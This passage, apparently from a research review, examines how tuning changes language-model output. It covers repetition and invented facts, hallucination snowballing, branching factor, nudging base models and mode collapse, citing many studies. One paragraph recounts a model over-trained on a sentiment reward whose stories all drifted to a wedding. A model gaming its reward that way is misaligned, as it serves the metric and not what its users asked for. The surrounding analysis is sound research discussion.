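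Within a single text, models usually gave correct facts first, then false ones, then repetitions. The set-up partly explains this order, since a fact can't be repeated until it has appeared once, and correct answers run out before a list reaches 25. The order is more convincing in the biographies, which didn't require a set number of facts. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky starts with accurate facts, then includes made-up parents and a made-up first film role, and then repeats earlier sentences.

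The intermediate stage, which Ivgi and colleagues call degenerate text, is harder to identify. It includes rephrased facts and lists whose entries differ by only a word or two. Ivgi and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by the text's length. Human biographies of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8. Weaker models' scores fall below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and stronger models' scores fall more slowly. This measure shows that variety shrinks with length, but it can't distinguish near-repetition from exact repetition. The evidence for three distinct stages is therefore weaker than the evidence for a trade-off between repeating and inventing.

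### What tuning might hide

Tuned models repeated fewer facts than their base versions and invented more. If this holds in ordinary use, tuning replaces obvious repetition with invented facts that a reader may miss. A study that measured only loops or coherence would then overstate the benefit of tuning.

Asking for lists of 25 exaggerates this effect. Once a model runs out of correct answers, it can only repeat, invent or stop, so less repetition leaves more room for invention. But the pattern remained when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt. Larger Pythia models then repeated 9.7 facts per list, compared with 16.4 for smaller models, and invented 6.2, compared with 2.9.

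Tuning might help most with the third option, stopping. Tuned models are more likely to produce an end-of-text token, and Llama 3 70B gave fewer facts of every kind after tuning because it stopped early or changed the subject. However, the share of its facts that were false rose slightly. When prompted to give only facts they were sure of, nearly all tuned models invented more than before.

These tests can't show which part of tuning caused the change, because Ivgi and colleagues compared finished models. They note that further preference tuning might teach a model not to invent facts. The change was smaller in Dolly, a version of Pythia with lighter instruction tuning, than in the tuned Llama and OLMo models.

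### Small models and artificial prompts

Most of these experiments used small models, which loop more often than large ones. Li, Lan and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply as models in the OPT family grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but fell little beyond that size. Even the 66-billion-parameter model wrote very repetitive text with greedy decoding. In the LoopGuard tests, larger models also lasted longer before looping. Results from a model with 750 million parameters can show how a loop works, but large models probably loop less often than those results suggest.

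How often a model loops depends as much on the prompt as on the model. Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured texts, such as tables and lists, but in none of its responses to prompts for ordinary prose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 16% and 7%. Feeding a model the same sentence 100 times is a good way to isolate the effect of repetition because nothing else changes, but it doesn't measure how often a model would repeat a sentence on its own. Estimating that requires ordinary prompts and the sampling settings people use. Some tuned models still loop under those conditions, including models that reason at length.

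### False statements that a model goes on to defend

Inventing a fact is worse if the model then builds on it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) made three sets of questions to test this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified the answer with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

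For example, a model might say that 10,007 is not prime and explain that it is divisible by 7. Asked in a new conversation whether 10,007 is divisible by 7, the same model might correctly say no. It could have avoided the false explanation, but it had already written the wrong answer and continued with text that fit that answer. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. A model that rejected every claim would also recognise all of its mistakes, so these percentages are more informative if the model also accepts true claims.

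This closely resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own output as evidence. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a simpler mechanism, in which words already in the text strengthen learned associations with whatever usually accompanies them. A mention of *The Lion King* makes Elton John more likely to come up, whether or not he belongs in the answer. A false statement could make further false statements more likely in the same way, without the model having anything like a belief. Whichever mechanism is responsible, the problem remained in both ChatGPT and GPT-4 after RLHF.

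Some later models show a similar pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely directly after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Errors would cluster anyway because some topics are harder for a model than others. When the comparison included only answers with both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 but still increased with model size.

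The paper concludes that false claims snowball faster in larger models, but ratios like these are hard to compare. If a small model makes an unsupported claim 60% of the time after a supported one, its ratio can't exceed 1.67, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A larger model that does so only 20% of the time could have a ratio of up to 5. The ratio could therefore increase with model size partly because larger models make fewer errors after supported claims.

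Errors could also cluster within an answer for reasons other than snowballing. A model may be more accurate about a scientist's work than about her childhood, so its false claims would cluster in the passage on her childhood even if none caused another. Researchers could test for snowballing more directly by replacing a true claim in a half-finished answer with a false one, having the model continue from both versions, and counting the errors that follow. Running this test on the base and tuned versions of the same model would show whether tuning makes a false statement less likely to lead to others.

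## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

A base model and its tuned version have the same size and pretraining data, so any difference between them must come from the later training or from how researchers prompt them. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, and *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) does the same, mainly for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Both groups found that tuned models put far more of their probability on a few next words. It is less clear whether this concentration keeps a long text coherent, and how much of it RLHF produces.

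### Predicting other people's text

Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of base and tuned models on nine collections of text. Three were typical of pretraining data, two contained news stories and scientific papers published after the models' release, one contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants. The tuned models predicted the text worse than the base models did on all nine collections.

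It is unsurprising that tuned models predict web pages and scientific papers worse than their base models do, since the later training didn't reward predicting them. The same result for conversations is more striking, because tuned models are used mainly for conversation. But a chat dataset records what other people and other assistants wrote. A tuned model has learned to give high probability to its own kind of answer, so its log loss is high whenever the recorded assistant answers differently.

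The tuned models might still have the ability but not use it. To check, Li and colleagues trained the base and tuned models further on text from each collection, using the ordinary next-token objective. The tuned models still performed worse than the base models. The researchers conclude only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover, which is fair because longer retraining might close the gap.

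Tuning also changes how the models rank possible next words, rather than only exaggerating their probabilities. Exaggeration alone, such as from lowering the temperature, raises log loss without changing the ranking, so Li and colleagues used a guessing game that depends only on the ranking. The models had to supply the last word of a story passage, and the score was the number of wrong words they ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for Llama 2 7B and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B model. The share of exact matches fell from 68.4% to 56.7% for the 7B model, but only from 67.6% to 66.5% for the 70B model. The larger model's first choice was therefore about as good as before, and most of the decline was further down its ranking.

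### Certainty about the model's own text

The result reverses when a tuned model predicts its own text. Li and colleagues had the models continue human-written openings with top-p sampling at p = 0.9, then recorded the probability of the most likely token at each step. This probability averaged nearly 0.9 for the tuned models. For the base models, it was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

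Another measure was the number of tokens in the vocabulary with a probability above one in 100 million. On its own text, a tuned model had far fewer of these tokens than a base model did, but on human text it had slightly more. Tuning therefore makes a model more certain within the region of text it tends to stay in, and a little less certain outside it.

This is almost the opposite of what exposure bias predicts, because human text is now less familiar to the model than its own output. That fits the idea that training a model on its own output familiarises it with the kind of prefixes it has to continue in use, but SFT on a uniform style of answer could have a similar effect. High certainty also doesn't prove that the text is good, since repetition loops produce it too.

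Low variety alone could explain the tuned model's certainty, since a model that always writes much the same thing can easily predict its own text. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the base version of Llama 2 70B on text it had written with greedy decoding, which removes all random variation. The base model was still less certain on this text than the tuned model was on sampled text. This comparison is demanding because greedy text tends to repeat itself, and repetition raises certainty.

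### One hundred answers to the same question

Li and colleagues examined how the tuned models' certainty affects whole responses. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts, such as a request for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and looked for word sequences that recurred across each set of 100.

In the tuned models, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60% of the responses to a prompt. This was almost twice the base models' figure, which must therefore have been a little over 30%. That is high enough to suggest that some shared sequences restate the question. About a quarter of the tuned responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

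Counting exact sequences misses passages that differ by a word and ignores order. Li and colleagues therefore lined up the 100 responses with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. It inserts gaps so that matching stretches fall in the same column, even if one response has an extra clause before them. The tuned responses overlapped more than the base responses at every stage, especially near the beginning and the end. Many responses diverged in the middle and then became similar again.

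An anchor span is a passage of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the responses. Thirty characters is five or six English words, so an anchor span can be much shorter than a sentence. In a diagram of answers about the gene-editing technique CRISPR, the tuned 70B model's responses contain several anchor spans in the same order, with varying text in between, while the base model's responses have none.

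Base models usually write more varied text, so their outputs would share fewer passages regardless of the cause. Li and colleagues compensated by sampling the base models at p = 0.7 and the tuned ones at p = 0.9. The percentages below are the shares of word sequences that were distinct.

| Sequences of | Llama 2 7B base, p = 0.7 | 7B tuned, p = 0.9 | Llama 2 70B base, p = 0.7 | 70B tuned, p = 0.9 |
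|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 17.3% | 17.3% | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| Three tokens | 30.7% | 32.7% | 37.6% | 32.7% |
| Four tokens | 39.8% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 44.2% |

The 7B models match well in variety, though the tuned one is more varied for longer sequences. The 70B base model is somewhat more varied than its tuned version, so a value of p between 0.6 and 0.7 would have been fairer. At p = 0.9 for both, 80.8% of the 70B base model's four-token sequences were distinct. The paper is inconsistent about which setting its summary graph of the alignments uses. The caption gives 0.9 for both kinds of model, but the main text describes the overlap as controlled for variety.

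Sampling both models the same way doesn't ensure that they perform the same task. A base model may not treat a bare question as something to answer, and responses of different kinds are unlikely to share sentences. Including worked examples in the prompt would have shown how much of the difference comes from this. Testing a model that had only been through SFT would have shown this too, as well as whether anchor spans depend on preference tuning.

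### Planning or low variety

The control for variety shows that the anchor spans aren't simply a result of tuned models writing less varied text everywhere, since base models with equally few distinct sequences didn't show similar spans in these tests. The variety in tuned models' text occurs in the stretches between fixed passages. Li and colleagues interpret the fixed passages as an implicit blueprint, which fits their argument that a writer must be able to predict its own writing in order to plan.

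For further evidence, Li and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state contains information about words it hasn't written yet. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden states from layer 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B and trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict the tokens one, two and three places after the next one. The probes were more accurate on the tuned model's text than on the base model's.

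The result has a simpler explanation than planning, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. If most answers to a question contain the phrase "it is important to note that", the rest of the phrase is easy to predict from its first few words. The researchers found that the base model's hidden states predicted the tuned model's future tokens better than the tuned model's hidden states predicted the base model's, as one would expect if the tuned text were just easier to predict. Three tokens is also a very short horizon for a plan, since an essay's structure spans hundreds.

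Anchor spans pose the same difficulty. A model that plans to end with a particular conclusion will keep arriving at it by different routes, but so will a model that has learned to follow any discussion of gene editing with a stock sentence about ethics. The answers overlap most at the beginning and the end, where human answers are also most formulaic. Without 100 human answers to each question for comparison, nobody can tell how unusual the overlap is.

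Researchers could test the two explanations by replacing an anchor span with a different but sensible passage and letting the model continue. A model with a plan should adapt its later spans to the new passage, whereas a model repeating a habit would produce the old ones even where they no longer fit. Researchers could also block the anchor spans during sampling and have readers judge whether the text becomes less coherent, as it should if the spans hold it together. Li and colleagues didn't measure coherence, so their results show that tuned models have a recurring structure, but not whether that structure makes the text more coherent. They also tested few model families and, because of the cost, didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

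### Branching factor

Yang and colleagues measured the same narrowing with a single number. Imagine all the responses a model might write as a tree that splits at each token. If H is the total entropy of a response and N its length in tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp(H / N).

A tree with B branches at each of N steps has B^N endings, and the branching factor is the value of B that gives this tree the same total uncertainty as the model. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 62 billion equally likely continuations, compared with about six for a branching factor of 1.2.

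The study sampled 50 responses per prompt using top-p sampling at p = 0.9, and calculated entropy over the tokens that remained after the top-p cutoff. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories, and the continuation of random strings. Over whole responses, tuning usually reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the beginning of a response, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

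Some of the drop at the start comes from the prompts. Yang and colleagues gave tuned models the chat format they were trained on, which marks where the answer begins. A base model has no such cue, so its first few words determine what kind of document it writes. When both versions of Llama 3 70B received worked examples and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, their branching factors on science questions were almost equal, at 1.31 and 1.28. The lower temperature accounts for part of this, but the gap between the two models clearly isn't always large.

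The cut at p = 0.9 may also enlarge the gap. If one token has a probability of 0.92, it is the only token kept, so the step's entropy is counted as zero, although its full entropy would be at least 0.28 nats. Such steps must be common in tuned models, given how high their top probabilities are.

Separate measurements suggest that the reduction doesn't depend on this detail. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task at temperature 1, choosing each token from the 100 most likely. Each cell gives the branching factor before and after tuning.

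| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Programming | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

Values aren't directly comparable across model families because each family splits text into tokens differently. Within a family, the size of the change varies widely. Tuning barely affected Qwen3 on mathematics because its base model's predictions were already very certain there. This supports the suspicion that recent pretraining, especially midtraining, does some of the narrowing before tuning.

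Cheng and colleagues object that branching factor ignores length. They add up the entropy over a whole response, including the uncertainty about when to stop, and find that tuning doesn't always lower the total. For Gemma 3's stories, it rose from 692 to 892 nats. Entropy per token fell, but the stories got longer. Dividing each total by the average entropy per token gives an average length of about 330 tokens before tuning and about 1,120 after.

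Those lengths matter for the claim that tuned models stay on course by stopping early. By the same calculation, Qwen3's stories grew from about 350 to 550 tokens after tuning, while Llama 3.1's shrank from about 660 to 440. Cheng and colleagues observe that base models often treat a story prompt as a short piece of text to complete. On this task, early stopping could be part of the explanation for Llama, but it can't be for the other two models.

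Branching factor also doesn't measure where in a text the choices fall. A model that picks between two words at each of two steps can produce four texts, and so can one that picks among four words at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. The second pattern resembles choosing a subject freely and then sticking to it, which is the kind of variety that planning allows.

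### Accuracy under looser sampling

If a tuned model has few plausible next tokens, the sampling rule should affect it less. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt and reasoning before each answer. They started with a common setting, a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, then relaxed it. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the starting accuracy.

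| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.3% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10% |

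The comparison of the base and tuned 70B models is some of the most direct evidence that tuning protects a text from bad draws in sampling. The two models were almost equally accurate under tight sampling, so the base model knew enough to answer the questions. Without truncation, it fell 12 points behind. The base model gave more probability to unsuitable tokens, and one such token in the middle of a calculation can spoil the answer.

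The tuned 8B Llama lost 20%, slightly more than the 70B base model, so the paper's summary that tuned models typically lose less than 10% doesn't fit the whole table. The experiment also measured only whether the final answer was right, so it can't show whether tuned models make fewer errors or recover from them better.

Yang and colleagues argue that lower branching factors also predict more consistent answers. Within each size, the model with the lowest branching factor had the smallest variation in accuracy between repeated runs, but the relation does not hold across sizes. The 70B base model and the tuned 8B model both had a branching factor of 1.31, but the standard deviations of their accuracy with single answers were 27.8 and 31.5 points. The DeepSeek 8B model varied much more than the tuned 70B Llama, even though its branching factor was lower (1.23 compared with 1.28).

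In another experiment, the researchers cut off the DeepSeek model's responses after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell with both cutoffs, and more sharply with the later one. They take this as a sign that the model had committed to a path, but it is weak evidence for planning. A new ending sampled from the same model after the same opening is, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the original ending, so average accuracy can't fall unless something else changed. Perhaps the openings came from unusually successful responses, or the sampling settings differed. Either would explain the drop without any commitment.

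### Steering a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mainly steers the model towards orderly text that the base model could already produce. On this view, a conventional opening such as "Sure" is enough to put the base model on a path with low uncertainty. They tested this idea with a method from *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024).

The method uses a large base model and a small tuned one. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. In an example from Fei and colleagues, 43 children try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many didn't make it, Llama 2 70B on its own answers 21 without showing any working. When a small tuned model supplies a friendly opening and later a prompt to begin reasoning, Llama works through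 the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17.

The threshold works because tuning mostly changes the positions where the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues defined a position as alignment-related if the tuned model's most likely token wasn't among the base model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 caught more than 80% of these positions, while only 11% of all positions fell below it. Small and large tuned models also tended to produce similar words there, which is why a small one can stand in for a large one. The table gives average scores on eleven standard tests, without worked examples.

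| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large tuned model | Large base model with nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

So words from a much weaker model, covering about a tenth of the text, recover most or all of what tuning the large model achieves on these tests. The small model determines where the response ends as well as how it begins, which is important for long texts. Whenever it steps in, it writes a short way ahead, and if it reaches an end-of-text token, the response ends there.

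Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3 70B as the base model and the tuned Llama 3 8B supplying the words, and measured the branching factor. Most of the nudges came early in a response. The branching factor fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

Part of this fall follows from the design, since the small model takes over at the steps where the base model is most uncertain. The more informative result is that the base model's uncertainty stays low afterwards, when it writes mostly on its own. A useful control would have a small base model supply the same number of words. If that lowered the branching factor just as much, the style of the words wouldn't be the cause.

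The experiment supports Korbak's view of tuning as selection among texts that the base model could already write. It also suggests that a base model often wanders because the prompt doesn't make clear what it is writing, and that a few words can fix this. The experiment doesn't show that nudged text would stay coherent for thousands of tokens. Most of the tests need only a short chain of reasoning, and a nudged model still needs help at every uncertain step.

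### Which stage of training does the narrowing

Developers rarely release versions of a model that have been through SFT but not preference tuning. Yang and colleagues found two projects that did, and measured the branching factor of stories at each stage.

In a public pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference tuning then reduced it only to 2.17, both with offline DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses. SFT therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total fall.

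OLMo 2 gave a mixed result:

| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT accounts for the larger share in the 7B model and DPO in the 13B model, whether the DPO percentages are relative to the base model or to the model after SFT. We can't tell whether size is the reason, because the comparison covers only two sizes and one kind of task, and the training recipes may also have differed.

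These results weaken the link between RLHF and narrower output. In the first pipeline, SFT did most of the narrowing even though it doesn't reward whole responses. The arguments about training on a model's own output apply to PPO but not to offline DPO, yet the two methods produced the same branching factor. If PPO does make long texts more stable, it must do so in a way that branching factor doesn't measure, for example by favoring better continuations without reducing their number.

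The remaining variant, iterative DPO, repeatedly samples new responses from the current model. It preserved some of the breadth that the other methods removed. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh samples expose the model to more of the possible responses, and they describe DPO and PPO as offline by contrast. But standard PPO also trains on fresh samples, so fresh samples alone can't explain why iterative DPO preserved more breadth than PPO. Differences in the data or in the strength of the training are at least as likely an explanation.

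Training on fixed examples can also produce a very low branching factor in long reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. On exam questions, they had lower branching factors than tuned Llama 3 models of similar size at every length Yang and colleagues compared, including the first tokens. So their low average doesn't come only from writing longer responses.

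### Whether uncertainty rises or falls

In most of Yang and colleagues' measurements, the branching factor falls as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. Cao and colleagues found instead that the entropy of base models rises. Both groups tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues agree with Yang and colleagues on base models. Cheng and colleagues' graphs show average entropy per token declining over the text in base models and staying steadier in tuned ones.

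The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Unmodified | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Top-k, k = 100 |
| Entropy covers | All tokens | Tokens left after the cut | Tokens left after the cut |
| Start of the text | 128 tokens of human writing | Questions, plots, headlines or random tokens | Questions, problems or story prompts |
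| Base models' uncertainty | Rises | Usually falls | Falls |

The sampling rule is the most likely reason, because changing it alone can reverse the direction. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran et al., 2020) showed this with the smallest version of GPT-2. With low values of k or p, the perplexity of the generated text fell as the text grew, and the text became repetitive, which the paper calls the boredom trap. With high values, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent, which it calls the confusion trap. The paper's method avoids both by measuring how surprising the recent tokens were and adjusting k at every step to bring the surprise back to a chosen level.

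Two opposing tendencies would produce this pattern. Repetition reinforces itself and lowers uncertainty, while unsuitable tokens make the text harder to continue and raise uncertainty. Truncation removes most of the unsuitable tokens but leaves the repetition. Applying this explanation to the Llama results is an inference, since Basu and colleagues tested GPT-2 models, which are much older and smaller. The value of p at which the direction reverses in a Llama model is unknown and could be above or below 0.9.

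Truncation also affects the measurement, and entropy could in principle rise over a text when computed on the full distribution but fall when computed after truncation. Suppose that early in a text two tokens have a probability of 0.48 each, and ten others share the remaining 0.04. The full entropy is 0.93 nats, and after a cut at p = 0.9 it is 0.69. Later, one token has a probability of 0.9, and a thousand unlikely tokens share the rest. The full entropy is now 1.02 nats, but after the cut it is zero. Truncation probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they included 5,000 tokens in the entropy calculation instead of 100.

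The openings also affect how uncertainty changes. After 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, it is clear what kind of text the model is continuing, and its uncertainty starts near the level for human text. A bare question or a string of random tokens leaves this open, so uncertainty should fall somewhat as the text takes shape. Yang and colleagues report a starting value of 12 for base models, or about 2.5 nats, which is close to the normal entropy of the Wikipedia continuations in Cao and colleagues' study. The base models in the two studies may therefore start from similar levels and move in opposite directions, although the different texts and the cut at p = 0.9 make this a rough comparison.

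Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the cause of the decline by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. They conclude that models narrow their own options as they condition on what they have written, and that tuning changes the level of the branching factor and how fast it falls, but not the fact that it falls. The decline also appears when the task is to continue random strings, where there is nothing to plan, so a falling branching factor can't be evidence of a plan.

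This experiment also bears on exposure bias. Uncertainty came down after the random tokens, whereas it should have kept climbing if strange text always led to stranger text. But the sampling was truncated throughout, so the models could hardly draw the rare tokens that might have kept them off course. A falling branching factor also does not mean that the text made sense again, since a model that responds to noise with a repetition loop would produce the same curve. Repeating the test with unmodified sampling and having people read the results would be a much stronger check on whether base models recover.

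Some of the decline in average entropy may come from responses dropping out of the average as they end. Cheng and colleagues average over the responses still running at each position, and they found that a base model's longer responses usually have lower entropy per token. The correlation between length and entropy was between −0.17 and −0.27 for stories and between −0.27 and −0.41 for programming. The responses still running at later positions therefore tend to be more predictable, so the average would fall even if every response kept a constant entropy. After tuning, the correlation moved in a positive direction in 11 of 12 comparisons, which would help explain why tuned models have steadier curves.

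Cao and colleagues found that human text stays about equally predictable from beginning to end, so a base model's curve departs from human writing whether it steadily rises or falls. To settle which it does, researchers would need to give one base model the same openings, sample with and without truncation, calculate the full entropy in both cases, and follow each text separately until it ends.

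## Studies of how much variety tuning removes

A low branching factor means a tuned model has few plausible next tokens, but its answers could still differ in what they recommend or conclude. Researchers measure variety more directly by sampling many answers and comparing them. The loss they find varies with the task, the training data and the kind of variety they count.

### The number 97

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of odd outputs from text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Mode collapse is a severe loss of output diversity, where a few responses take nearly all the probability. When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the GPT-3 base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings,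 text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, at a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, it favoured the highest number.

Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. The model almost always answered "are bugs real?" with the claim that there was no one answer. At a temperature of 1.4, its replies hardly changed. At 1.9, they followed the same template until the model sampled a nonsensical token, and then became incoherent. Suppose that one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.95%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.05%. At a temperature of 1.9, the unsuitable tokens' combined probability rises to about 71%, while that of the sensible alternatives rises to only about 6%.

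janus also rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue with greedy decoding, which resembles the test of replacing an anchor span. The new text fitted each change for as long as it had to, then usually returned to the same conclusion, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. One rewrite did lead the model to say that they probably are. That conclusion suits almost any discussion of the question, so these examples can't separate a plan from a habit.

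janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later added a correction at the top saying that several credible sources had since said OpenAI didn't use RLHF for text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, where janus had done the work, says OpenAI instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The later post repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. On four number prompts, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'. Readers also pointed out that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so janus's comparison with davinci may include differences unrelated to tuning.

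One reply in the forum debate was that the loss of entropy was real but intended. If a model assigns an 80% chance to a statement being true, a user wants the answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four replies out of five and "no" in the fifth. This is a good defence for factual questions, but it doesn't apply to random numbers, where the user has asked for variety.

A collapse can also go undetected when entropy is measured one token at a time. janus recounts Paul Christiano's anecdote about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up at a wedding party, usually after a sensible transition. A commenter on the later post points out that such a model could have ordinary entropy at every token, since many different passages can lead to a wedding. The anecdote also fits poorly with the idea that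 narrowness keeps text on course, because the model's stories all left their original subjects to reach the same ending.

### Comparisons across models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with SFT. RLHF generalised better to inputs unlike the training data, but its summaries were less varied, both when it summarised one text repeatedly and when it summarised different texts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions. This comparison therefore doesn't give a single figure for how much variety RLHF removes.

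In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts found that base models did better than tuned ones on tasks that call for unpredictable output, such as choosing random numbers. This extends janus's observation beyond a single OpenAI model, but the study doesn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended requests that have many good answers. Answers from the same model resembled each other, and so did answers from different models, so switching to another company's model may not give users much more variety. The similarity between models suggests a shared cause, such as overlapping pretraining text, training answers written by the same few models, or raters with similar tastes, rather than a problem with one developer's raters or reward model.

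### Wording and content

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured several kinds of variety in the same answers. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

The lexical measure counts distinct word sequences and adjusts for the amount of text. The semantic measure uses a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averages the distances between the lists. A third measure uses the same lists to calculate an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 mean the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

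| Stories | Base model | Tuned to reason first (Think) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic variety | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of different stories, out of 16 | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

The tuned model used more varied wording but told fewer distinct stories. Counting only distinct words would have made it look as if tuning increased variety. Some of the increase in distinct words may have come from tuning removing loops, since repeated phrases lower the count.

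The semantic figures may exaggerate the loss of useful variety, because a base model's answers would score as very diverse if they included a story, a forum comment and a list of writing tips. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned stories were therefore probably better individually, though a reader who wanted 16 different ideas would not have got them.

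### Viewpoint

Answers that score as similar on the semantic measure can still take opposite sides. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers agree or contradict each other. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its semantic variety, but its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The reverse was true of Instruct, the version tuned to reply directly. Think's result isn't clearly better, because the classifier can't distinguish a model that represents several opinions from one that is just inconsistent.

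Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish the view a model gives by default from the views it can give on request. The distinction is useful because a narrow default does little harm if the user can change it. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one answer for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They did a separate training run for each side of six values, favouring that side throughout the run.

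Early in the first pass through the SFT data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt told them to, even on topics left out of the training. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects. Few of the failures were outright refusals. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view.

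This experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but the results may not apply to typical commercial training, because real preference data mix many values and topics. The damage also appeared more slowly when the models wrote freely. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, though enough training weakened this ability too.

### The stage at which variety is lost

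Earlier studies traced the loss of variety to different training stages. Karouzos et al. report that Dang et al. (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT, Peeperkorn et al. (2025) the loss in stories to DPO, and O'Mahony et al. (2024) the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Olmo 3 allows a better comparison because its developers put one base model through several training sequences.

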